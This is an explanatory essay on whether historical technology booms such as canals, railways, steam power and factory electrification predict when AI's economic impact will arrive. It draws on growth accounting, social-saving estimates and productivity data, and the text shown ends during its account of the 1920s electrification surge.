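# Do historical technology booms predict how fast AI's economic impact arrives?

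## What does it mean for a technology's economic impact to arrive?

A technology boom is a period of several years in which investment in a new technology rises far above its earlier level. Canals and railways had booms in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, electricity in the decades around 1900, and computers and the internet toward the end of the twentieth century. AI is in a boom now. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and a few other hyperscalers, the companies that build and run the largest data centers, have sharply raised their spending on buildings and chips. Most of the earlier technologies eventually made economies more productive, though often years or decades after the investment. Forecasters use that record to estimate when AI will raise economic growth, but they disagree about what it implies.

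In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades", much as the electrification of factories did. Others draw on the same history to argue that the payoff has begun. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, estimated that US productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade, and took this as the start of a "harvest phase" after years of investment (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). That same weekend Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that he saw no sign of AI in the figures for employment, productivity or inflation. Fortune (2026) described a third reading, based on a research brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, in which the present resembles the early 1990s, when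 economists saw little return on heavy computer spending shortly before productivity surged.

People can mean different events when they ask when AI's economic impact will arrive. A company that has borrowed to build data centers may mean the arrival of paying customers, which it needs within a few years. A government preparing for displaced workers may mean job losses, and would like to know whether they are five years away or thirty.

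Most of the current boom concerns generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. As of late 2026, these systems write and test software, carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, and solve research problems in mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, as a mathematical example. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

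### General purpose technologies

The comparison with steam and electricity rests on a concept from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. A general purpose technology is one used across most industries that keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, label the three criteria pervasiveness, improvement and innovation spawning. (Economists shorten the term to GPT, which is also the name of a kind of AI model, so the full phrase is safer.)

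The criteria matter because they separate technologies that raise productivity once from those that keep raising it. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) gives the example of a better bread oven. Bakers become more productive as the oven spreads, but once every bakery has one, growth stops and output stays at the higher level. According to *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), a general purpose technology avoids this limit because each improvement in the core technology, and each invention built on it, starts a new round of adoption before the previous one ends.

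Baily and colleagues find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI meets all three criteria. Use is spreading, programmers already delegate work to coding tools built on the underlying models, and the hardware keeps getting cheaper. They put the price of a graphics chip at more than $1,100 per teraflop (a trillion calculations a second) in 2007 and about $20 in 2024. They add that AI may be an invention in the method of invention, meaning one that makes research more efficient.

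Jovanovic and Rousseau point out that most technologies meet each criterion for a general purpose technology to some extent, so these technologies differ from others only in degree. Electricity and information technology both qualify, but electricity spread faster and more evenly across American industry, while the price of computing fell at least a hundred times faster than the price of electricity had. Putting AI in the same category is a reason to expect large effects eventually, but it doesn't establish when they will arrive.

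### Five dates

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, describe the order in which economists usually expect things to happen. The technology improves and gets cheaper, firms then invest in it and adopt it, and gains in national productivity come last. Within that sequence there are at least five moments that someone might call the arrival of the technology's impact:

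1. First workable use: the technology does a useful job outside the laboratory.
2. The investment peak: spending on the buildout reaches its highest level before falling back. Nobody can identify this date until the fall has happened.
3. Wide adoption: some stated share of people or firms use the technology. The time between first workable use and this point is the adoption lag.
4. Revenue that covers costs: customers pay enough to cover the running costs and to give investors a return on what they put in.
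5. A rise in measured productivity: official statistics register faster growth in output for a given amount of work and equipment.

Estimates of how long a technology takes to affect the economy depend on how its start and its impact are defined, and the choice can change the answer by decades. Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry worked out how to generate electric current in the 1830s. *The AI Moment?*, a speech by the president of the San Francisco Fed (Daly 2026), starts there and counts nearly 100 years to the productivity gains of the 1920s. But factories could not buy electric power in the 1830s. The first large central power station opened at Pearl Street in New York in 1882. Jovanovic and Rousseau, who wanted a rule that would also work for computers, start the electric era when electricity supplied 1 percent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry, which they put at 1894.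 Productivity growth picked up only after 1915, about 33 years after Pearl Street opened and about 21 years after the 1 percent mark.

Their rule puts the start of the computer era in 1971, when Intel released its first microprocessor, although a mainframe had already predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election. AI's start date is ambiguous in the same way. Daly traces AI to research in the 1940s and 1950s, so the field was nearly seventy years old when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and she says of the long wait that "we are already well into it". Carollo and colleagues count from ChatGPT's release, which makes the technology less than four years old.

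When a technology has arrived also depends on how much use counts as adoption. Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup survey from the end of 2025 in which 50 percent of American workers had used AI at work at some point and 13 percent used it daily. AI reached half the workforce in about three years if any use at work counts, but it was still far from that level if only daily use counts.

A boom can also reach one of these dates early and another late. An EconoFact article on past investment booms notes that investors in railways and in the internet saw their expectations dashed, and that the gains to the wider economy were limited in the short to medium term but the long-run returns were sizeable. One reason is that revenue goes to the companies that sell a technology, while much of the productivity gain goes to those that use it. A railway company can go bankrupt and still leave its customers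 with cheap freight, because the track remains. A seller can also earn well from a product that does little for its buyers' output.

Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found that steam, electricity and computing all had big effects on productivity, but only after a lag, which was long for steam and electricity. The University of Sussex's press release on his study, *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, gives three causes: the technology improves in small steps, the equipment gets cheaper only gradually, and firms need time to reorganize around it. Soto and colleagues similarly argue that tests of what an AI model can do measure technical feasibility, and that a firm still has to fit the model into its own systems before the model saves any money.

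Productivity statistics can also be slow to show an acceleration. Data published in 1995 and 1996 gave no sign that American labor productivity was accelerating, Daly recalls, but later revisions showed that the acceleration had begun before 1995. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, distrusted the official numbers because they clashed with the surge in computer investment, and he argued that interest rates did not need to rise. Even when the statistics show a rise in productivity, its cause can be unclear. Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist, writes in an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group that US labor productivity has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, up from about 1.5 percent in the 2010s. The pickup started when AI investment was still tiny relative to the economy, so AI is unlikely to have been the sole initial cause, even if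 it contributes now.

### Measuring productivity

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates labor productivity by dividing the real (inflation-adjusted) output of goods and services by the hours worked to produce them. This is the figure most headlines use. Its weakness is that it can rise simply because each worker has more equipment, which costs money.

Total factor productivity corrects for this. It is output per unit of all measured inputs combined, including labor and capital (buildings, machines, software). Economists calculate it with an identity that splits economic growth into its sources:

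output growth = capital share × capital growth + labor share × hours growth + total factor productivity growth

The capital and labor shares are the fractions of total cost that go to each input, and they add up to one. Suppose capital's share is 0.4 and labor's is 0.6. Over a year, the capital stock grows by 5 percent, hours worked by 1 percent and output by 3.6 percent. Capital accounts for 0.4 × 5 = 2 points of the output growth and hours for 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points. The remaining 1 point is total factor productivity growth. Labor productivity grows by 3.6 − 1 = 2.6 percent.

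If companies build data centers so quickly that the capital stock grows by 7 percent, and nothing else changes, output grows by 2.8 + 0.6 + 1 = 4.4 percent and labor productivity by 3.4 percent. Total factor productivity growth is still 1 percent. An investment boom can therefore raise labor productivity, the headline figure, before anyone has found a better way of working. Forecasters who say that AI "shows up in productivity" should specify whether they mean labor productivity or total factor productivity.

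Total factor productivity is what remains after subtracting the measured inputs, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics also calls it the residual, and errors in any other term end up in it. If firms invest in something that statisticians do not record, such as retraining staff, the residual will be too low at first and too high later (the productivity J-curve). The business cycle also distorts it, because firms run people and machines harder in busy years, which raises output. *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey 2026) uses a San Francisco Fed measure that removes this effect. Headline labor productivity grew at an annualized 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025, while growth over the year was 0.2 percent on the adjusted measure. Brynjolfsson's figure for 2025 is 2.7 percent, so figures for the same economy at about the same time range from 0.2 to 2.7 percent.

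### Forecasting from past cases

A reference class forecast starts from a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. The forecaster finds out how those cases turned out, uses the typical result as a base rate, and then adjusts for whatever is unusual about the new case. For example, someone estimating how long a kitchen renovation will take would ask how long the neighbors' renovations took before looking at the builder's schedule. The method guards against optimism, because plans rarely allow for unforeseen delays.

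Forecasting from past cases works best when there are many of them and an obvious way to choose them, and general purpose technologies offer neither. The usual list is steam, electricity and computing, perhaps with the internal combustion engine. Steam's productivity gains came only after 1830, decades after James Watt's improved engine of the 1770s. Kishtainy describes the gains from computing as unprecedented in speed and size, and expects AI's gains to come faster than those of the earlier technologies. A forecaster who averages all the cases will get a different answer from one who extends the trend across them, and people also dispute whether AI belongs with these technologies at all.

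### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This is a much higher bar than being a general purpose technology, since computers are a general purpose technology and did not change the economy that much. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, describes AI that might have this large an effect by eventually replacing human labor in most domains. He thinks the closest analogues to such a change would be the industrial revolution and the Neolithic revolution, when people took up farming.

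Syverson estimates that earlier general purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. An extra 1.25 points a year for fifteen years leaves output per hour about 20 percent higher than it would have been. Some AI enthusiasts talk of an extra 5 to 10 points a year, which no whole economy has recorded. An extra 7.5 points a year would roughly double output per hour within ten years, compared with its previous path.

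But transformative AI doesn't have to look like that at the start, since the industrial revolution didn't. Steam added little to British growth before 1830 because the industries that used it were a small part of the economy. An industry that makes up 5 percent of output and becomes 10 percent more productive every year adds only half a percentage point to annual national growth.

The growth accounting identity gives some idea of the later stages. In an ordinary economy, adding machines without adding people soon brings diminishing returns because there is nobody to run them. If AI systems could do most of the work themselves, adding chips would in effect add workers. Capital's share of costs would climb, and growth would depend mainly on how fast companies could build. For illustration, with a capital share of 0.8 and a capital stock growing 15 percent a year, capital alone would contribute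 12 points of annual growth, against 2 points in the earlier example. Hours worked would stay flat or fall, so labor productivity would rise at least as fast as output.

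## How long did canals and railways take to pay off?

Railways made their largest contribution to British productivity between 1850 and 1870, twenty to forty years after the first modern line opened. By 1850, most of the network's investors had made heavy losses. American railroads and canals in both countries also tended to benefit their users more than their investors, although a few canals earned investors very high returns.

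The table gives the dates of five events in each of the four booms, any of which can count as the technology's arrival. Several dates are approximate because no government measured national productivity at the time.

| | British canals | American canals | British railways | American railroads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First workable use | 1763, Bridgewater Canal reaches Manchester | 1825, Erie Canal opens in full | 1830, Liverpool and Manchester Railway | About 1830 |
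| Investment peak | 1793 for approvals | Late 1830s | 1846 for approvals, 1847 for spending | About 1872, then a larger boom in the 1880s |
| Wide adoption | Almost 1,000 miles by the early 1790s | About 3,300 miles by 1840 | Main routes open by the early 1850s | Coast to coast in 1869, dense network by 1890 |
| Revenue that covers costs | Before 1790 for early canals, never for many later ones | Within about ten years for the Erie, never for many others | Early 1840s for the 1830s lines; later lines fell far short of their plans | Many bankruptcies after 1873, a return of about 3 percent in 1890 |
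| Rise in productivity | Local gains from 1763 | Local gains from 1825 | Largest in 1850–70 | Large by 1890 |

### Canals

The Duke of Bridgewater financed his own canal to carry coal from his mines at Worsley to Manchester. When it reached the town in 1763, the price of coal there halved, according to the Canal & River Trust's *The canal age*. Other promoters copied him. The University of Leeds' *Canals and commerce* cites a count from the time of almost 1,000 miles of canal completed in Britain between 1760 and the early 1790s.

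These first canals mostly made money, and their profits set off the canal mania. Parliament had to approve each canal, so the number of approvals roughly tracks the excitement. Narron and Skeie, economists writing on the New York Fed's blog, count one approval in 1790, six in 1791, seven in 1792 and twenty-one in 1793. The capital Parliament authorized rose from £90,000 to about £2.8 million over the same years. Only people who came to a church in Stony Stratford could subscribe for shares in the Grand Junction Canal, and traders set up an exchange in Liverpool to deal in canal shares.

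Building the canals took much longer than raising the money for them, and the wars with France made construction more expensive. Stevens, in *Waterways of England and Wales*, blames rising construction costs for the failure of many schemes, including some fairly good ones. The Grand Junction Canal's promoters had estimated that it would cost £400,000. It cost about £1.5 million and opened in full in 1805, according to Tring Local History's *The Grand Junction Canal*. The Canal & River Trust counts 44 Acts of Parliament for new canals between 1791 and 1795, and few of those canals made money for their investors. The Herefordshire and Gloucestershire Canal never paid a dividend.

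Even successful canals could take decades to pay off. Work on the Leeds and Liverpool Canal began in 1770 and finished in 1820, at a cost of £1.2 million. By 1829, according to the history site Forging Modernity, its £100 shares sold for £470 and paid £18 a year. That was an 18 percent return on the original share price, but the original shareholders had waited a long time for it, and someone who bought in 1829 earned under 4 percent. Arnold and McCartney (2011), in *Veritable gold mines before the arrival of railway competition*, caution that canal dividends were not always a reliable signal of earnings, given how companies kept their accounts.

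In the United States, state governments took most of the risk. New York borrowed about $7 million to build the Erie Canal, which ran 363 miles from the Hudson River to Lake Erie, and finished it in 1825 after eight years. The canal's economic impact and revenue arrived quickly and together. The cost of moving a ton of freight between Buffalo and New York City fell from about $100 to $10 or less, and by the late 1830s tolls had brought in enough to repay the construction debt.

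Other states saw the tolls and borrowed to build their own canals, often over harder ground or along routes with fewer customers. Pennsylvania's system had to cross the Allegheny Mountains and never recovered its cost. After the financial panic of 1837 the states' revenues shrank, and by 1843 eight of them had defaulted on debts they had taken on for canals, railroads and banks. Railroads then took much of the canals' traffic. EconoFact cites the canals as a technology that lost its market to the next one, and suggests that the same could happen to today's language models.

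### The Railway Mania

The success of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, prompted a first boom in the mid-1830s, when Parliament authorized 59 new railways with about £36.4 million of capital, according to Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*. Share prices slumped in 1837. The lines went over budget but became profitable within a few years of opening. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, presents the episode as a rare exception to the rule that speculative manias end badly.

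The second boom, known as the Railway Mania, was about twice as large. Parliament approved 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845, 4,538 in 1846 and 1,354 in 1847 (Odlyzko, 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*). Share prices peaked in the summer of 1845. Construction started about a year after approval and took several more years, so spending did not peak until 1847, at about £44 million, when the national government's entire budget was about £50 million. In 1850, Parliament approved only 8 miles of new railway, but companies were still spending more on construction than in any year before 1845. Shareholders had already sunk so much money into the lines that finishing them for a small return seemed better than abandoning them for nothing.

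Private individuals supplied practically all the capital for Britain's railways, whereas governments helped in other countries. The network tripled from 2,240 miles in 1844 to 6,890 in 1851, though Roberts's *AI and the railway mania* estimates that about a third of the authorized lines were never built.

Railways seem to have disappointed investors because promoters underestimated costs and overestimated revenue. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, finds that promoters typically promised to build a line for about £20,000 a mile and take in £2,000 a mile each year, or 10 percent of the construction cost before running expenses. Actual costs were 50 to 100 percent higher, and the new lines seem to have taken in only £1,000 to £1,500 a mile, so annual revenue was between 2.5 and 5 percent of cost. The East Anglian Railway's promoters expected to spend £8,786 a mile and take in £1,070 a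 mile each year. The line cost £18,342 a mile, and in 1855, after years of service, it took in £687 a mile.

Multiplying Odlyzko's figures for mileage and revenue per mile gives total railway revenue of about £7.3 million in 1844 and £13.8 million in 1850. Customers' spending on rail travel and freight had almost doubled, but the companies were running three times as much track, so revenue per mile had fallen by more than a third.

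An index of railway share prices fell by 64 percent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Charlotte Brontë wrote that her shares in the York and North Midland, which had once reached £120, had fallen to £20. Ordinary shareholders bore most of the losses. Parliament had limited how much railways could borrow, so few companies went bankrupt and lenders mostly avoided losses. The main established lines kept paying dividends, but at a lower rate. In 1855 the *Economist* admired the railways as engineering but wrote that "commercially, they are great failures".

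### Were the investors irrational?

Odlyzko argues that investors had trustworthy evidence on demand but ignored it for several years, until the lines opened. Rough arithmetic supports him. Parliament authorized about 9,400 miles of railway from 1844 to 1847. If every mile had earned the promised £2,000 a year, the new lines would have added £18.8 million to the £7.3 million that railways earned in 1844, more than tripling the industry's revenue. Any single line might have met its forecast, but it was much less likely that all of them would.

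Campbell and Turner tested a popular explanation, that the buyers were amateurs, against two lists that Parliament printed of subscribers to new railways. Women and clergymen, the stereotypical naive investors, put up 1.2 percent of the capital. Merchants put up 30.7 percent, and gentlemen, military officers and nobles together put up 34.3 percent. At least 30.6 percent of the Scottish subscribers already owned bank shares. However, the list for the peak of the boom includes only subscriptions of £2,000 or more, and neither list covers people who bought shares on the market later. The Great Western Railway's shareholder registers, which help to fill this gap, show that women and inexperienced investors were more likely than merchants to have bought at high prices and held on as the shares fell.

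The historian R. A. Bryer argued that wealthy Londoners, with the government's help, used misleading accounts to swindle middle-class investors in the provinces, a claim that *The railway mania of 1845‐1847* (2003) examines. Campbell and Turner's results are hard to reconcile with this argument. Directors of established railways supplied 15.3 percent of the capital for the new ones. Members of the committees that promoted new lines did no better than other investors at first and picked worse lines in the long run. Odlyzko also gives fraud a minor role, even though George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, falsified accounts. Construction stayed just as expensive after the crash, when professional accountants were checking the books, so corruption probably wasn't the main reason for the high costs.

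Campbell (2012), in *Myopic rationality in a Mania*, finds that investors forecast short-term dividends well and priced shares sensibly given those forecasts, but could not predict later dividends. The way companies sold shares made their errors larger. Investors paid a deposit of about 10 percent and owed the rest when the company asked for it, so if a £20 share with a £2 deposit rose by £2, they had doubled the money they had put in. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that this let many schemes raise money at once, and that later calls for the remaining payments put downward pressure on share prices.

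I think these findings are mostly compatible, if "irrational" covers a bad forecast that sensible people shared. Campbell and Turner show that many investors were experienced, but experienced people can still misjudge traffic. Odlyzko traces the investors' delusions to the boom of the 1830s, when speculative lines had paid off and the sceptics had looked foolish. In effect, investors judged their odds from a single past case. The older lines' revenues held up while the new lines disappointed, probably in part because the best routes already had railways.

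### The American boom that broke in 1873

American railroads also date from about 1830, but their most famous crash followed a boom after the Civil War. Companies doubled the network from about 35,000 miles in 1865 to 70,000 in 1873, and finished the first line to the Pacific in 1869. They paid for construction largely with bonds, many sold in Europe, and the federal government added land grants and loans.

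Jay Cooke, a banker who had financed the Union army, agreed to fund a second northern route to the Pacific, the Northern Pacific Railway. Roberts writes that worries about overcapacity and distrust of railroad securities drove down the price of its bonds. Cooke's bank failed in September 1873, and a financial panic followed. According to EconoFact, railroads were by then trying to sell more bonds than investors wanted, and many railroads went bankrupt.

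Debt made this bust different from the British one. A British railway that earned too little could cut its dividend and carry on, but an American railroad that could not pay interest on its bonds defaulted. Companies still laid more track in the 1880s than in the years before the panic of 1873.

### Fogel's social saving

Measuring what railroads added to the economy requires an estimate of what it would have looked like without them. The economic historian Robert Fogel made this estimate for the US economy of 1890 in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). His measure, the social saving, is how much more it would have cost to move the same goods by the next best means.

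Without railroads, farmers would have used wagons, rivers, lakes and canals. Fogel began with the long-distance trade in grain and meat, and found that freight charges by water were lower than by rail. On charges alone, railroads had a negative social saving. He then added the costs that freight charges leave out, and after that the cost of getting crops from farms to nearby markets:

| Item | Millions of dollars a year |
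|---|---|
| Long-distance freight charges, water minus rail | −38 |
| Cargo lost on the water | 6 |
| Loading and unloading between vessels | 16 |
| Extra wagon haulage | 23 |
| Canal and river works that taxpayers paid for | 18 |
| Larger stocks of goods, because boats were slow and canals froze | 48 |
| **Long-distance total** | **73** |
| Extra haulage from farms to nearby markets | 94 |
| Lost rent on farmland too far from water | 154 |
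| **Total** | **321** |

The $321 million was 2.7 percent of national output in 1890, which was about $12 billion. The American economy was growing fast enough to make up that amount in under a year. Fogel concluded that railroads were useful but not indispensable, which surprised many historians.

Anyone who lost the railroads could keep shipping the same goods at the higher cost, and might find something better to do, so the social saving should be an upper limit on the loss, but only if the rest of the economy is working efficiently.

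### Why later estimates are larger

Removing a railroad also changes where people can profitably farm, live and manufacture. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, captured these effects with a measure called market access. They computed the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties, by rail or by water, and then measured how close each county was to all the others. Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation*, gives a simple approximation:

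market access of county c ≈ sum over all other counties d of (τ<sub>cd</sub><sup>−θ</sup> × L<sub>d</sub>)

Here L<sub>d</sub> is the population of county d. The trade cost τ<sub>cd</sub> is the total cost of delivering a dollar's worth of goods from c to d, including the goods themselves, and θ measures how sharply trade falls as that cost rises. Suppose θ is 3 and a city of 100,000 people lies at a trade cost of 1.5. The city adds 100,000 ÷ 1.5³, or about 30,000, to the county's market access. If a new railroad cuts the trade cost to 1.25, the city adds about 51,000. A county can therefore gain market access from track built hundreds of miles away.

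Donaldson and Hornbeck then compared the rise in farmland values across counties whose market access grew by different amounts between 1870 and 1890. They estimated that removing all the railroads in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60 percent, and that more canals or better roads would have recovered little of the loss. Because farmland earned only a small part of national income, the loss came to 3.2 percent of the whole economy, not much above Fogel's 2.7 percent.

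The large increase came when Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, dropped the assumption that the rest of the economy was efficient. In census data, manufacturers spent on average about 80 cents on materials, labor and capital for each dollar of revenue. Hornbeck and Rotemberg take this as a sign that firms were producing too little, perhaps because they could not borrow enough or had the power to keep prices high. If a railroad brings such a firm new customers and its sales grow by $1 million, it spends $800,000 more on inputs and adds $200,000 of value. Fogel's method counts only the savings on freight and leaves out the $200,000.

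The railroads increased production in places where extra production was worth more than it cost, but they did not fix whatever was holding these firms back. Between 1860 and 1880, a county whose market access grew by one standard deviation more than another's had 20 percent more growth in productivity, which Hornbeck and Rotemberg define as revenue minus costs.

Their national estimate depends heavily on what would have happened to the population:

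- If the country had the same number of people in 1890, losing the railroads would have lowered productivity by 5.5 percent. Adding Fogel's 2.7 percent for dearer transport gives 8.2 percent, about three times his estimate.
- If fewer people had come to the United States, so that workers were as well off as before, the loss would have been 27 percent.

The 8.2 percent figure is more useful for forecasting output per worker. Spread over the forty years to 1890, it is about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. The 27 percent figure is an estimate of how much railroads enlarged the American economy, and much of it comes from the country having more workers, who would have worked elsewhere without the railroads. Canals would not have been a good substitute. Hornbeck estimates that losing the railroads would have reduced GDP by 24 percent even with Fogel's proposed extra canals, compared with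 27 percent without them.

### Steam

Railways were one use of steam power, an older technology. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to British output per worker after that. For each period, he multiplied the growth in steam equipment per worker by that equipment's share of national income, then added the gain from steam power becoming cheaper to supply.

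| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Between 1760 and 1800, steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3 percent a year. But steam engines earned only 0.1 percent of national income, so this growth added only about 0.004 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. From 1850 to 1870, horsepower per worker grew only slightly faster, at 5.2 percent a year, but steam's share of income was 1.2 percent, so the contribution rose to about 0.06 percentage points a year.

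Crafts measured the second effect with Fogel's method. Steam power cost £7.9 per horsepower per year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, after adjusting for inflation. British industry used about 9.7 million horsepower in 1910, so the lower cost saved about £37.7 million that year, or 1.8 percent of GDP. Spread over forty years, that is 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

Steam engines spread slowly because for a long time they weren't worth buying. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal for work that had taken earlier engines 30 pounds, but water power was still cheaper in many places, and in 1830 British industry got as much power from water as from steam. High-pressure engines reduced coal use to 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century, once engineers could build boilers that were safe and cheap enough. The Economist's *The AI boom* also cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues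 that Britain was short of capital for machines until factory owners had reinvested enough of their profits.

Crafts put the lag between Watt's engine and steam's major impact at about 80 years. In the version he published a year later, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), he dated the peak to about a hundred years after the invention. Measured from the first high-pressure engines in textile mills, in the 1840s, the lag would be only a decade or two. Even at its peak, steam added less than half a percentage point a year, well below the 1 to 1.5 points Syverson gives as typical of general purpose technologies.

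These figures probably understate steam's effect after 1850. Crafts left out indirect gains, such as factories clustering in cities and steamships expanding trade, and his social saving method is open to Hornbeck and Rotemberg's objection. He thinks including the indirect gains would strengthen his conclusion about timing, since most came late. He expects few such gains from railways before 1850, because canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow. The American Midwest had fewer waterways, which may be one reason railroads mattered more there.

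### Revenue and economic impact

Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the $8 billion of capital in American railroads in 1890 earned a social return (the return to everyone in the country) of 48 percent a year, or about $3.8 billion. The railroad companies captured 7 percent of that, about $270 million, which is a private return of 3.4 percent.

The 48 percent figure seems to assume that the population would have been smaller without the railroads. Recalculating with a fixed population gives a social return of roughly 16 percent, of which the railroads kept about a fifth. Under either assumption, most of the gains went to others, including farmers whose land rose in value and manufacturers who found new customers.

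In Britain, the largest economic gains from railways came just after investors' worst years. Railway shares hit bottom around the end of 1849. Trains ran about 60 million miles a year in the early 1850s and 200 million by the mid-1870s, on a network whose main routes the Mania's investors had already paid for. Of the 0.16 points a year that railways added from 1830 to 1850, 0.14 came directly from the building, which gave the country more railway capital per worker, and only 0.02 from railways becoming more efficient. Over the next twenty years, the efficiency gains were seven times larger.

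Low revenue during a bust is weak evidence about a technology's eventual value to the economy. It is better evidence that companies built too much, or built in the wrong places. Odlyzko (2016) reports the economist Mark Casson's finding that the British rail system at its peak, just before the First World War, had 50 percent more track than it needed. Odlyzko and the historians William Quinn and John Turner doubted that a bubble had been a good way to get the railways when Harford (2025) asked them about it for *Are bubbles good, actually?*, although people often say that the Mania benefited the country even as investors lost heavily.

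## Why did electricity take decades to raise factory productivity?

American factories made their largest productivity gains from electricity in the 1920s, about forty years after the first central power stations opened. Economic historians usually say it took this long because owners had to rebuild their factories around the electric motor before it helped them much. Later studies of individual counties and factories complicate this explanation, because the gains seem to have come much sooner where power was cheap.

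Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station began selling power in 1882, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* An electric motor probably drove factory machinery for the first time in 1883, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). In 1899, motors still provided less than 5 percent of the power that drove American factory machines.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

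Devine reconstructed the change from the reports of engineers who worked through it. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned line shafts, metal rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were running, and turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop a whole room. Belts between floors ran through holes in the ceiling that let fires spread.

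At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and left everything else alone. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement, powered by a dam upriver, drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. For a small workshop, a motor was usually cheaper than a small steam engine, which wasted fuel, but a large factory could still make its own steam power for less than electricity cost. Some old plants never changed more than the engine, and one shoe factory in Maine used a motor to turn its line shafts until 1962.

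In the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Managers could shut down one department while the others kept working and put related machines together. Buildings could take new shapes too. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, where belts from a central shaft would have been hard to run.

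Driving machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But energy made up about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a factory's product, so even the largest saving lowered total cost by less than 1 percent. An owner who thought of electricity as a cheaper way to turn shafts had little reason to adopt it quickly.

The last step was to give each machine its own motor, which engineers call unit drive. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines, because it needed much more motor capacity. Ten machines might each need 5 horsepower at full load but average only 1. A single 10-horsepower motor can drive the whole group, since their peak loads rarely coincide, but separate motors need 50 horsepower in total. Devine reports that unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity.

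Unit drive removed the shafts, and most of the benefits came from that:

- **Layout:** Machines could stand in the order in which the work passed through them, so workers carried materials shorter distances.
- **Handling:** Overhead cranes could run anywhere in the building, because no belts were in the way.
- **Buildings:** Roofs no longer had to hold up heavy shafts, so a factory could be a light, single-story structure with skylights.
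- **Interruptions:** A broken motor stopped one machine, and a company could add a new department without halting the old ones.

In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports that electric driving had often raised output by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The reports came from early adopters who chose to describe their results to an engineering society, so they probably overstate what an average factory would have gained. They still suggest that the gain in output was many times larger than the saving on coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

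### The surge of the 1920s

The table uses the shares of factory power that Devine reports and growth rates calculated from his productivity indexes.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive power | Output per hour, growth a year over the previous decade | Output per unit of capital, growth a year over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 1.4% | −1.0% |
| 1909 | Just under 25% | 1.3% | −1.6% |
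| 1919 | 53% | 1.1% | −1.9% |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6% | +4.3% |

Factories adopted electric motors fastest between 1909 and 1919, when output per hour grew most slowly. Between 1919 and 1929, they increased output by 64 percent while using 5 percent fewer hours of work and only 8 percent more capital. Because output per unit of capital also rose, extra equipment explains little of the gain in output per hour.

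Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew 0.2 percent a year from 1909 to 1919 and 5.3 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, according to David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*. Because the First World War disrupted the earlier decade, they also compared the 1920s with the years before the war. Output per hour grew 1.5 percent a year from 1899 to 1914 and 5.1 percent a year in the 1920s, so a rebound from the war cannot explain most of the change.

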